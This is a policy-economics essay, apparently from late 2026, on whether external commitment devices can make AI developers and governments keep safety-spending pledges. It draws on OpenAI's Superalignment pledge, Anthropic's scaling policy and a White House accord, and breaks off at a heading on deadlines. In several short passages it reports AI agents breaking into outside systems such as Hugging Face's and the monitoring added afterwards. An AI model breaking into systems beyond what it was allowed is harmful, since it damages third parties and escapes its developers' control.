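# Whether external commitment devices can bind AI developers and governments to safety spending

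## Why money promised for AI safety may not be spent

AI developers and the governments that oversee them have promised to put resources into making advanced AI systems safe. Safety spending means the money, computing power and staff time used to reduce the harm these systems may do. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind spend on safety when their staff study why models misbehave, test them for dangerous abilities before release, or secure them against theft. Governments do so when they run testing institutes, give research grants or employ people to enforce rules. At a developer, safety work competes with capability research, which makes AI systems more powerful and needs the same chips and often the same people.

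Whoever promises to spend money may prefer to use it for something else by the time the promise comes due. An external commitment device is an arrangement outside the promiser's control that penalizes breaking the promise or makes breaking it impossible. For example, a government that has given control of interest rates to an independent central bank cannot easily cut them before an election.

### How much goes to safety now

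Few public figures show how much AI developers devote to safety. The most informative comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and published statistics on its own operations in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. About 6% of the compute (computing power) that the company used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026) dates the week to July 13–20. Anthropic called the figure conservative because, when work advanced safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work. However, the figure covers only one week, and Anthropic calculated it itself. The company plans to let outside evaluators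 monitor such figures.

Anthropic's draft prospectus for a stock-market listing gave no figure for its spending on safety research, according to *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* in The Indian Express, but a rough estimate is possible. Compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, in Tom's Hardware, attributes $2.38 billion of that to serving paying customers and at least $5.93 billion to training, research and internal use. If 6% of the $5.93 billion went to safety throughout the half-year, safety compute cost about $360 million. This estimate applies one week's share to six months and excludes salaries, so it indicates only the rough scale of spending.

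The 20% figure that circulates for OpenAI is easy to misread. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported the compute overhead of a new monitoring system. The percentage is the extra compute OpenAI needs to watch the model runs it monitors, as Xataka explained in *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*. OpenAI did not claim to devote a fifth of its chips, budget or researchers to safety.

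There is no agreed total for government spending on AI safety. The money is spread across institute budgets, grant programmes and regulators' payrolls, and any total would depend on which of it counts as safety spending. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, told Gilson (2026) that the right number "is way bigger than anything we're spending now", but he did not give a figure for current spending.

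### How much people have asked for

The best-known target for safety spending comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in which Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They argued that developers cannot yet see how a large model reaches its decisions, or test it well enough to rule out dangerous abilities, and that training bigger models will not fix this by itself. The work needs dedicated researchers, and few people were doing it. Estimates from before 2024 found that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety. Without breakthroughs, they warned, developers must either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind rivals who are willing to take more risks.

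That is a good argument for spending much more, but not for one-third in particular. The paper gives no calculation for the fraction and describes it only as comparable to what funders spend on capabilities. A third of Anthropic's $5.93 billion for the half-year would be about $2 billion, compared with the $360 million estimated above.

Jones did attempt a calculation. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, begins with the figure of roughly $10 million that US agencies use for the value of one life when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to a person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head. He then imagines a society that divides its income $y$ between consumption $c$ and spending on risk reduction $x$. The more it spends, the lower the probability $\delta(x)$ that AI kills everyone at the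 end of a period of about ten years. Society chooses $x$ to maximise

$$u(c) + (1-\delta(x))\,\beta V, \qquad c + x = y$$

where $u(c)$ is the benefit of consuming now, $V$ is the value of the life people would go on to live, and $\beta$ discounts the future. At the best choice, the last dollar brings the same benefit in either use. Writing $s$ for the share of income that goes to risk reduction, Jones rearranges that condition into

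$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times v$$

Here $\eta$ is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and $v$ is the value of remaining life in years of consumption. Jones uses deliberately low values of 0.01 for $\eta$, 1% for the risk, and 180 years for $v$ ($10 million divided by average consumption of $56,000). Their product is 1.8%, so even with these values a society should spend nearly 2% of its income.

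His full model gives a higher figure. Its baseline assumes that the risk of extinction is 1%, that money could remove half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. Because nobody knows the true inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations across a range of them. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP, and in 65% of the runs it was at least 1%, which for the United States means more than $310 billion a year. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. For instance, cutting the baseline risk from 1% to 0.1% lowers the best level to zero.

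The weakest part of the analysis is $\eta$, because nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of safety research removes, and Jones assumes a range instead of estimating one. His figures are also for what a whole society should spend, and do not translate into a share of any one company's budget. They do show that, if the spending works, someone who thinks the risk is fairly small and cares nothing for future generations can still have reason to want far more of it than there is now.

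*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models one developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the simulations, committing to a constant share for safety before learning how well safety research works made outcomes only slightly worse, unless the safety work also sped up capability. This result is suggestive at best, because the model takes its risk judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and its starting shares (50% capability research, 5% safety, 45% customers) are assumptions. Still, the result weakens the objection that the effect of safety research is too uncertain for a developer to fix a share years ahead.

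### Why a sincere promise can fail

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a problem they called time inconsistency, in which a plan that is best for someone when they announce it is no longer best for them when the time comes to carry it out. One of their examples is a flood plain. A government that wants nobody to build there announces that it will never pay for dams. But once people have built houses, protecting them is the better course, so the government pays for the dams. People who foresee this don't believe the announcement, so they build.

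A developer that pledges resources to safety gets the rewards before it has to deliver. Suppose it announces that it will devote a fifth of its compute to safety over the next four years, roughly as OpenAI did in 2023. Journalists and customers trust the company more, researchers who care about safety take jobs there, and legislators may decide to wait before regulating. By the time the company must hand over the chips, the researchers have signed their contracts and the legislators have moved on to other business. The company then has little more to gain from keeping the promise, and breaking it would free compute for a new model.

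A company may fail to spend the money it promised for AI safety even if its executives meant the promise and their values have not changed. This can happen simply because the company is rewarded for making the promise before it has to pay for it. A company that expects to make more promises has some reason to keep this one, since breaking it would make the next one worth less. That reason weakens when managers believe that the next two years will decide who leads the industry.

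Time inconsistency also hurts developers who would have kept their word. Outsiders who understand the problem discount every pledge, so an honest developer gets less trust and fewer recruits than it deserves. It would gain from an arrangement that kept it from breaking its pledge later, and might therefore accept a constraint that it could have fought.

Postponing safety spending is a milder failure than never doing it, but it still reduces safety. In Gan's model, safety knowledge reduces every later risk, so a given amount of safety compute protects more when the developer uses it early. A company that honours its pledge in full, but spends most of the money in the last year, therefore improves safety less than if it had spent the money earlier.

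Rivalry adds a separate difficulty, which Jones described to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Each laboratory reasons that the others will race whatever it does, and that it may be safer than they are, so it should race too. A developer would still face this problem even if it completely solved its own time inconsistency. Anthropic's public position fits this pattern. It has committed to admitting outside evaluators, but according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, it will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too.

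Governments face both problems. A minister can announce a safety institute at a summit and get credit for it immediately, but the money has to come from later budgets. The finance ministry will have other demands on that money, and an election may have put someone else in charge by then.

### Who loses from the spending

Many of the people who would rather spend the money elsewhere are close to the decision. Within a developer, capability teams want the chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides it among training, research and serving customers. Giving chip time to a safety team therefore means denying it to another team that asked for it.

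Anthropic also told prospective investors that customer demand exceeds the compute it has. It took in $16.29 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, or about $6.80 of revenue for each dollar of serving cost. At that rate, the $360 million of safety compute estimated above could have earned around $2.4 billion. The true figure is probably lower, because the next customer usually pays less than the average one and chips installed for research may be poorly suited to serving customers. But even a quarter of that amount would exceed the $360 million budget, which gives Anthropic a strong incentive to sell the compute to customers instead.

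Investors want revenue and have reason to worry about Anthropic's obligations. Its contracts for chips, data centres and rented computing capacity could cost as much as $807 billion over ten years, though some are conditional, according to a New York Times tally reported in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. In its draft prospectus, the company describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as necessary to stay competitive, and the returns on safety investment as unclear. This gives investors a reason to prefer spending on the next model to spending on safety.

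Developers sometimes bear these costs without outside compulsion. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and introduced its monitoring system, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. Both decisions cost money, but a company that has just had an embarrassing break-in, or fears a theft, is protecting itself as well as the public. Developers don't face the same pressure to fund research that mainly guards against harm to other people years from now.

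When safety spending comes from public money, taxpayers lose, as do the ministries whose programmes would shrink. If a government makes the industry pay through fees or rules, the industry's lobbyists oppose the spending too. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, shows what one company can achieve when a decision matters greatly to it. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let it sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. That dispute concerned exports, not safety budgets, but the same lobbyists would oppose a levy on chips.

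Election money is a newer channel of political influence. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But the industry is divided. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for government regulation in September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Huang replied that AI companies would pace themselves safely, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

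The economist Mancur Olson explained in the 1960s why a small group whose members each have a lot at stake often defeats a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety levy would cost five companies $1 billion each and bring 300 million people a benefit worth $20 each. The levy is worth having, since the benefit totals $6 billion and the cost $5 billion. But each company would spend tens of millions of dollars to stop it, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to defend $20, and each person can hope that others will do the work. Safety spending is an extreme case because it succeeds when accidents do not happen, and many of the people it benefits live abroad or are not yet born.

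Olson's argument describes a tendency, and the public sometimes pays attention. Lau and colleagues report that in an NBC exit poll for the American midterm elections of November 2026, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The question doesn't separate safety from electricity bills and land use, so it doesn't measure support for safety budgets. Public attention also fades, while the companies keep employing lobbyists between elections.

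### When a promise holds

One inequality, common in the economics of law enforcement, puts these pressures in a single frame. Let $B$ be what the promiser gains by breaking the promise, $C$ the penalty if someone enforces it, and $q$ the probability that someone does. The promise holds when

$$qC \geq B$$

that is, when the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain.

Suppose a developer could gain $300 million by diverting its safety budget to a new product, but would face a $1 billion penalty if caught and punished. The developer does better by breaking its promise if the chance of enforcement is below 30%, and by keeping it if the chance is higher. At 20%, for example, the expected penalty is $200 million, which is less than the gain.

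The probability $q$ combines the chance that somebody notices the breach with the chance that somebody is then willing to act on it. If an auditor would detect a diversion half the time, and the regulator would punish half of what the auditor found, $q$ is only 25% and the promise in the example fails. A developer can also lower the chance of detection by labeling other work as safety work. Even certain enforcement fails when the penalty is smaller than the gain. If diverting the compute were worth $2.4 billion, the upper figure for Anthropic above, a $1 billion penalty would not deter a company that was certain to pay it. The gain also tends to grow as competition intensifies, while a law or contract usually fixes the penalty in advance, so a penalty that was large enough at first can become too small.

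The penalty for backing down can be political or reputational as well as monetary. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has studied statements and actions that carry such penalties, known as costly signals. Its examples include public commitments to test models, heavy investment in testing facilities, and agreements to undergo continuing verification. Building an expensive testing facility shows that a company was serious when it spent the money, but the company can still cut the facility's staff the next year. Continuing verification is more binding because later breaches also carry a penalty.

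Four kinds of device try to make the inequality hold for safety spending:

- A **deadline** that the promiser cannot move sets a date after which delay brings a consequence that the promiser dislikes more than spending the money.
- An **independent body** takes over the decision or the checking, so that the promiser must pay in votes, delay, money or reputation to set its judgment aside.
- **Money out of reach**, for example in a trust fund or a bond, leaves the promiser little to gain from a change of mind because it no longer controls the funds.
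- A **treaty** gives other governments a reason and a means to respond to a breach, and if it binds rivals as well, it reduces what anyone gains by cheating.

Whether a commitment device is external depends on who can undo it. A company's own safety committee, or a rule that its board adopted and may repeal, is internal however sincerely people follow it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is one of many less clear cases. The trust has no financial stake in the company and elects directors to its board, but thezvi points out that the founders, acting with the employees, can overrule it. The trust can make a change of course slower and more visible, but it cannot hold the company to a safety budget if the founders and employees agree to spend the money on something else.

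## What happened to pledges that no outsider could enforce

Since 2023, AI developers have made several public safety promises that no outsider could enforce. A commitment device is worth using only if it works better than a plain promise, so the record of these pledges is the baseline for judging the devices.

### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, for use over the next four years.

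OpenAI's pledge was one of the few safety pledges to contain a number, but its terms were loose. It covered a fifth of the compute that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, not a fifth of what it would have later. If the company's total compute grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total. OpenAI also did not say how it would spread the compute over the four years, so it could have given the team very little until the last year and still claimed to be on schedule.

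OpenAI's management could change the team's compute allocation at any time, and the team had to request chips from the same executives who supplied everyone else. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying it would spread the work across its other research groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A few days later Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to the promised 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

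This evidence is testimony, most of it anonymous, and some of the witnesses had fallen out with the company. It doesn't establish how much compute the team received. But Leike had run the team and knew what it had asked for, and the team closed with three years left on the promise. Both $q$ and $C$ in the condition $qC \geq B$ were low, because outsiders could not see who was using the chips, and the insiders who could see had no remedy except to resign.

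### The White House commitments of 2023

In the same month, seven companies agreed to voluntary safeguards with the Biden administration. Eight more signed later that year, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) records that Apple joined the following July, bringing the total to 16. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) contains an unofficial copy of the text. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models before release, share information about risks, help people recognise AI-generated content, and invest in securing unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft.

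The companies gave up little by signing, and none of them promised an amount of money, compute or staff. The Atlantic's *AI Companies Are Trying to Have It Both Ways* (2023) noted that they were already taking many of these steps and that some of the wording was vague. Albert Fox Cahn, who ran the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, told the magazine that the companies could ease the pressure for regulation while carrying on as before.

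Researchers later scored all 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, using what each company had publicly disclosed about its behaviour. The average score was 54%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that spent heavily on security without disclosing it would score zero, and companies have good reasons to keep security details from attackers. Still, a public promise to invest in security is of little use to the public if 11 of 16 companies show no sign of having kept it. A high disclosure score is also weak evidence about spending. OpenAI ranked first because it disclosed the most about its safety work, yet by Fortune's account it left its best-known safety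 team short of compute.

### If-then commitments and Anthropic's promise to pause

A developer may reasonably object to paying now for protection against abilities that its models do not yet have. If-then commitments are meant to address that objection. The developer promises that if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability, it will delay releasing or even developing the model until certain protections are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment.

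His main example is a model that could guide a malicious novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer first defines that ability as a tripwire. It then tests its models, preferably on easier tasks that a model would master before reaching the tripwire, so that it gets an early warning. Once a model gets close, the developer must make it very hard for users to extract the dangerous advice and for terrorists to steal the weights. If the developer can't do both, it must not release the model or even store it.

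This arrangement has a political advantage because people who expect dangerous models next year and people who never expect them can accept the same promise. The second group thinks it will cost little more than the testing. The promise can also affect budgets before any tripwire is crossed. Anthropic reported, without giving figures, that its security, misuse-prevention and research teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to be ready for the stricter protections in its own policy.

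Anthropic had published that policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into AI safety levels, based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms, and required stricter protections at each higher level. Anthropic also committed to pausing development or release whenever its protections fell behind its models. Its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

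Anthropic did keep part of its pledge. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with the protections of its third safety level, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone build a weapon. But about a week earlier, it had narrowed the security standard for that level to exclude protection against sophisticated insiders, and it was this narrower standard that it met.

A trigger sets when a promise comes due, but the developer still controls everything else. It chooses the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results. It can also rewrite the policy before the model reaches the threshold, without breaking its promise. A model powerful enough to reach the threshold is probably also the most valuable product the company has ever built, so $B$, and with it the temptation to rewrite the policy, is largest just when the company has to decide.

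Other developers made more flexible commitments from the start. Google DeepMind's framework, as Karnofsky described it in 2024, did not tie particular protections to particular capabilities, and it let the company add "additional protocols" instead of halting. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its own framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had included a similar exception in October 2024.

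In February 2026 Anthropic went further and replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause whenever the company's protections were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer hold back development if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks its models pose instead.

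Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone might make the world less safe, since the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company also argued that test results had turned out to be ambiguous about whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no single firm could afford or achieve the security needed at the highest levels. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had reviewed a draft and told Time he worried that without clear thresholds, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

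The point about pausing alone is serious and may well be right. But Anthropic already had well-funded rivals in 2023, when it made the promise and got credit for it. It later learned that the rivals would not follow and that Congress would not act. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a company changed its mind because of new evidence or because the promise became burdensome, and a company that can amend its own policy never has to prove which it was.

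### The White House Accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). It contains 308 words, according to KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. Trump called it "morally binding". How far it binds anyone depends largely on its verbs. *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*, by thezvi, reproduces the full text.

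The signers write that "we believe each company should implement" four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, a team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board that receives the reports. A company that never hired an auditor could still truthfully claim to believe that companies should hire one. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States said that any government lawyer would immediately strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody can show that such statements are false, and would want "will" or "shall" instead.

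The signers of the Accord promise only one action in the wording a lawyer would want, which is that the companies "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". The Accord uses "will" in only one other place, where the signers predict that the four steps "will give" the public confidence.

In the last and firmest sentence, the signers call the controls and audits critical and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". That commits them to the four layers, but they gave no date, amount or measure of success. A company with thousands of employees could therefore satisfy the wording with an internal team of three.

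The National Law Review pointed out that the Accord also has no penalties or supervising agency, sets no qualifications for auditors and does not require anyone to publish an audit. Each company may choose and pay its own auditor. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* judged that the commitments go little further than what leading developers had already announced. OpenAI, for example, already had a board committee of the kind described, and thezvi observed that during the Hugging Face break-in the committee was either kept uninformed or failed to act. The Accord matters more for Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which had opposed an earlier plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a standard-setting body.

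An existing law might give the promise some force. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, explained that the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices and may treat a company's failure to keep a public commitment as deception.

This route to enforcement is real but narrow. The commission would need a statement specific enough to be false, and the closing sentence of the Accord is the best candidate. It would also have to bring the case under an administration that has just told the industry to police itself. For a first deception, the commission usually obtains an order against the company, and fines follow only if the company breaks the order. So $q$ and $C$ are both above zero, but probably not by much.

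The promises have since become more specific. The administration's AI task force met the six companies on December 3, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the deadlines that the White House announced. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. They also "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the January date. A company that misses this last deadline has not broken a promise, because the review is only an aim. But anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor, so the deadlines make a breach easier to notice, although the penalty has not changed since September.

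David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told KSL that the Accord was "no substitute for hard law" and that only weeks now separate one generation of models from the next. At that pace, a company could train and release a new model under the old arrangements in the three months between the signing and the deadline for hiring an auditor.

### What a pledge can achieve without enforcement

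Supporters of voluntary pledges have a good reply to this record: a pledge can prepare the way for a law. This was Karnofsky's first argument for if-then commitments. Nobody in 2023 knew how to write a sound legal test for a dangerous model, but companies would find out which rules worked by trying their own.

Governments have made some voluntary safety practices mandatory. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 built on the voluntary commitments and required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. In 2025 California passed a law requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which a few companies had already been doing voluntarily. The Accord's signers wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps".

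But attempts to turn pledges into law can fail or be reversed. Trump repealed Biden's order on the first day of his second term. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 commitments, told Sanger (*Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, 2026) that the Biden administration had always known voluntary pledges would not be enough. California's law lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version with a justification, so a developer can still weaken its commitments, but it is harder to do so quietly. A company can also use a pledge to argue that no law is necessary, as Cahn complained in 2023.

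A second defence is that breaking a promise damages a company's reputation, which costs it money. Mehta said the companies' biggest incentive to keep their word is that people will use their products more readily if they trust them. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that more than seven in ten voters in a Quinnipiac University poll preferred candidates who favour stricter AI safeguards.

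Any penalty OpenAI suffered for breaking its compute pledge seems to have been small compared with the value of the chips. Leike moved to Anthropic within weeks, and losing senior researchers to a competitor hurts a company. Yet in October 2024, less than five months after the Fortune report, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion. One case can't show what they would have paid if OpenAI had kept its promise. Customers who choose between chatbots mostly compare what the products do for them, and few would ever hear whether a research team got the compute it requested.

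A model in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts, Santos and Pereira, 2022) helps explain what unenforceable pledges lack. In it, developers race for dominance in some field, and each can work safely or save time by taking risks. Punishing all risk-taking backfires in some cases, because it also slows development where the danger is small and society would benefit from speed. The alternative is to let developers choose whether to sign a binding safety agreement, and to punish only those who sign and then break it. This produced good outcomes across the short-race scenarios studied, whether the punishment came from an institution or from other developers.

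The result supports voluntary pledges that developers are free not to sign, but that expose those who do sign to a penalty they would otherwise escape. Neither OpenAI's compute pledge nor the White House commitments included such a penalty. The model does not settle who would detect violations or why rivals would punish them, and real developers are far fewer and more varied than the simulated ones.

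### When rivals might hold back on their own

The companies may need no outside penalty, because a disaster would hurt each of them. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, worked out when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government help. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop its technology, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. A disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm is beyond the level known to be safe. Both firms then risk permanently losing their profits, and the risk does not fall as the leader moves further past that level.

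A firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate $\alpha$ and falls with its rival's at rate $\beta$, where $\alpha$ is the larger. If two equally advanced firms both race, their profits grow at the rate $\alpha - \beta$. If they both keep pace with safety, profits grow at only $g(\alpha - \beta)$. Pacing together is at least as profitable as racing together when

$$\lambda^{\text{eff}} \geq (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

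Here $\lambda^{\text{eff}}$ is the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would reduce the value of racing as much as the actual, changing risk does. The right-hand side is the growth the firms give up by slowing down.

For example, suppose racing would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year and safety knowledge advances at half of racing speed. Pacing then costs the firms 10 percentage points of growth a year, which is worthwhile for them only if racing carries a risk of about 10% a year of ending both businesses. Jones's baseline risk, 1% over about a decade, is far lower. However, an accident that led governments to shut the industry down for good would also count as a disaster in this model, even if it killed nobody, and an executive might well think such a shutdown more likely than extinction.

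Two firms may fail to hold back even when both would be better off doing so. Fudenberg and Koh found that equally advanced firms cannot sustain restraint at low levels of risk in the kind of equilibrium they mainly study, where firms respond only to current positions. At intermediate levels, both racing and restraint are possible, because each firm does what it expects the other to do. Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the risk is high.

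Firms in the model show restraint because the reward for cheating is limited. When one firm pulls ahead, the other races until it catches up. The threat works only if the other firm notices the lead. Developers often use a new AI system internally before they release it, so a firm could build up a large lead in secret before anyone responded. Fudenberg and Koh show that a longer delay before rivals can see such progress makes cheating more attractive.

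An unenforced pledge could do the most good when the risk is intermediate. A public statement is easy to make, but if it persuades each firm that the other will hold back, holding back becomes the profitable choice. A pledge could not do this when the risk is low, because each firm would gain by breaking its own promise even if it believed the other's.

The firms in this model choose only their speed. They cannot buy faster progress on safety, so the analysis does not show whether they would pay for safety research. Such research would support restraint in the model, because faster safety progress (a higher $g$) reduces what firms lose by pacing and lets pacing last across a wider range of risks. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. The model also has only two firms, whereas six companies signed the Accord.

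### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

An attempt at coordination began in September 2026, when Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that developers should create more powerful models more slowly until safeguards could catch up. According to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, he thought the most effective method was to regulate all the leading American developers and require transparency, outside audits and permanent evaluators inside each company. Sam Altman agreed and committed OpenAI to admitting evaluators too, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right".

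Anthropic promised unconditionally to admit evaluators, but its promise to slow down was conditional. According to the Center for American Progress, the company later wrote that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Until somebody builds a mechanism that meets all of those conditions, Anthropic and OpenAI can both continue at full speed without breaking their word.

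A conditional promise can still be useful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm whose rival always races does best to race too unless the risk of disaster is high, so a promise to slow down alone would often be against its own interest. A public offer to slow down together may change what the rival expects. It also avoids the weakness that Anthropic gave as its reason for abandoning the pause in February. However, outsiders cannot tell whether a company making such an offer is sincerely waiting for the others or is pleased that they have not slowed down.

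The requirement that pacing be lawful is an obstacle because competing companies that agree to improve their products more slowly may be breaking antitrust law. Amodei said the government would need to issue a narrow waiver. The Center for AI Safety notes that a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to slow their products' improvement. Companies can now point to the Accord's promise of regular meetings, which thezvi considers close to a waiver in practice. But it is not a formal waiver, and the White House's approval doesn't prevent other plaintiffs from suing. The meetings are supposed to cover standards and best practices, which need not include speed.

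The Accord does not mention pacing, as the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus pointed out in the Nautilus report. The administration next set up an interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, which is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The milestones that CNA reported from the December 3 meeting concern auditors, internal controls and board reviews, and none limits how fast a company may develop its models.

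The Center for American Progress reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training in the summer of 2026 after their models broke into outside systems, but largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. In late September, OpenAI announced that it would not release its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. In each case, a company was reacting to an immediate danger. The slowdown Amodei proposed would have to continue even when no company had just been embarrassed and each could gain by speeding up first.

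## How a fixed outside deadline can end a political stalemate

People can agree that somebody must pay for AI safety and still spend nothing, because each side hopes the other will pay. Developers may want taxpayers to fund a national testing institute, for example, while the finance ministry wants to charge developers a fee. A fixed deadline may end such a stalemate. The theory comes from economists who asked why countries let debt and inflation grow for years after almost everyone accepted that the growth had to stop. Public finance also provides the best evidence on whether such deadlines work.

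### Why both sides wait

*Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1989; journal version 1991) describes a political stalemate as a war of attrition, in which each side accepts continuing losses in the hope that the other will give in first and bear more of the cost. In the model, a government with growing debt covers part of its deficit in a harmful way, such as printing money. Two groups agree that taxes must rise to end the deficit, but whichever group concedes will pay more than half of the increase. Meanwhile, inflation hurts both groups, and neither knows how badly it hurts the other.

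Each group keeps asking whether one more month of waiting is worth the loss. It gives in when

$$h \times W = c$$

where $h$ is the chance that the rival surrenders in the next month, $W$ is how much better it is to win than to concede, and $c$ is the loss from waiting another month. At first, a group has reason to hope that its rival is suffering badly and will soon surrender. Each month without a surrender makes that less likely. Eventually the hope of winning no longer covers the monthly loss, and the group that suffers more from the delay gives in first.

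This kind of delay depends on uncertainty about which group suffers more from waiting. If everyone knew, that group would concede immediately, since waiting would only add to its losses. An unequal division of the cost also prolongs the delay, because it makes winning more valuable. If each group had to pay half regardless of who conceded, neither would have a reason to hold out. Countries also wait longer if they have made inflation easier to live with, for instance by linking wages to prices.

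Alesina and Drazen point out that groups often accept terms they had earlier rejected. Raymond Poincaré's successful plan to stabilise French finances in 1926 closely resembled the one that had failed in 1924. Two more years of losses had made such a plan acceptable.

Suppose that in the dispute over the testing institute, each month of delay costs the developers and the ministry 1 each (the unit could be $10 million), and winning is worth 12 more than conceding. To keep the example simple, the two sides are identical and know it, so each is unsure only about when the other will give in. The developers would wait if their chance of winning in the next month were above 1 in 12, and concede now if it were lower. The stalemate can therefore continue only if each side gives in at a rate of 1/12 a month. Since a surrender by either side ends the stalemate, it ends at a rate of 1/6 a month and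 lasts six months on average.

By then each side has lost an average of 6 by waiting, which is what an even chance of winning 12 is worth. On average, neither does better than if it had conceded on the first day.

### What a deadline changes

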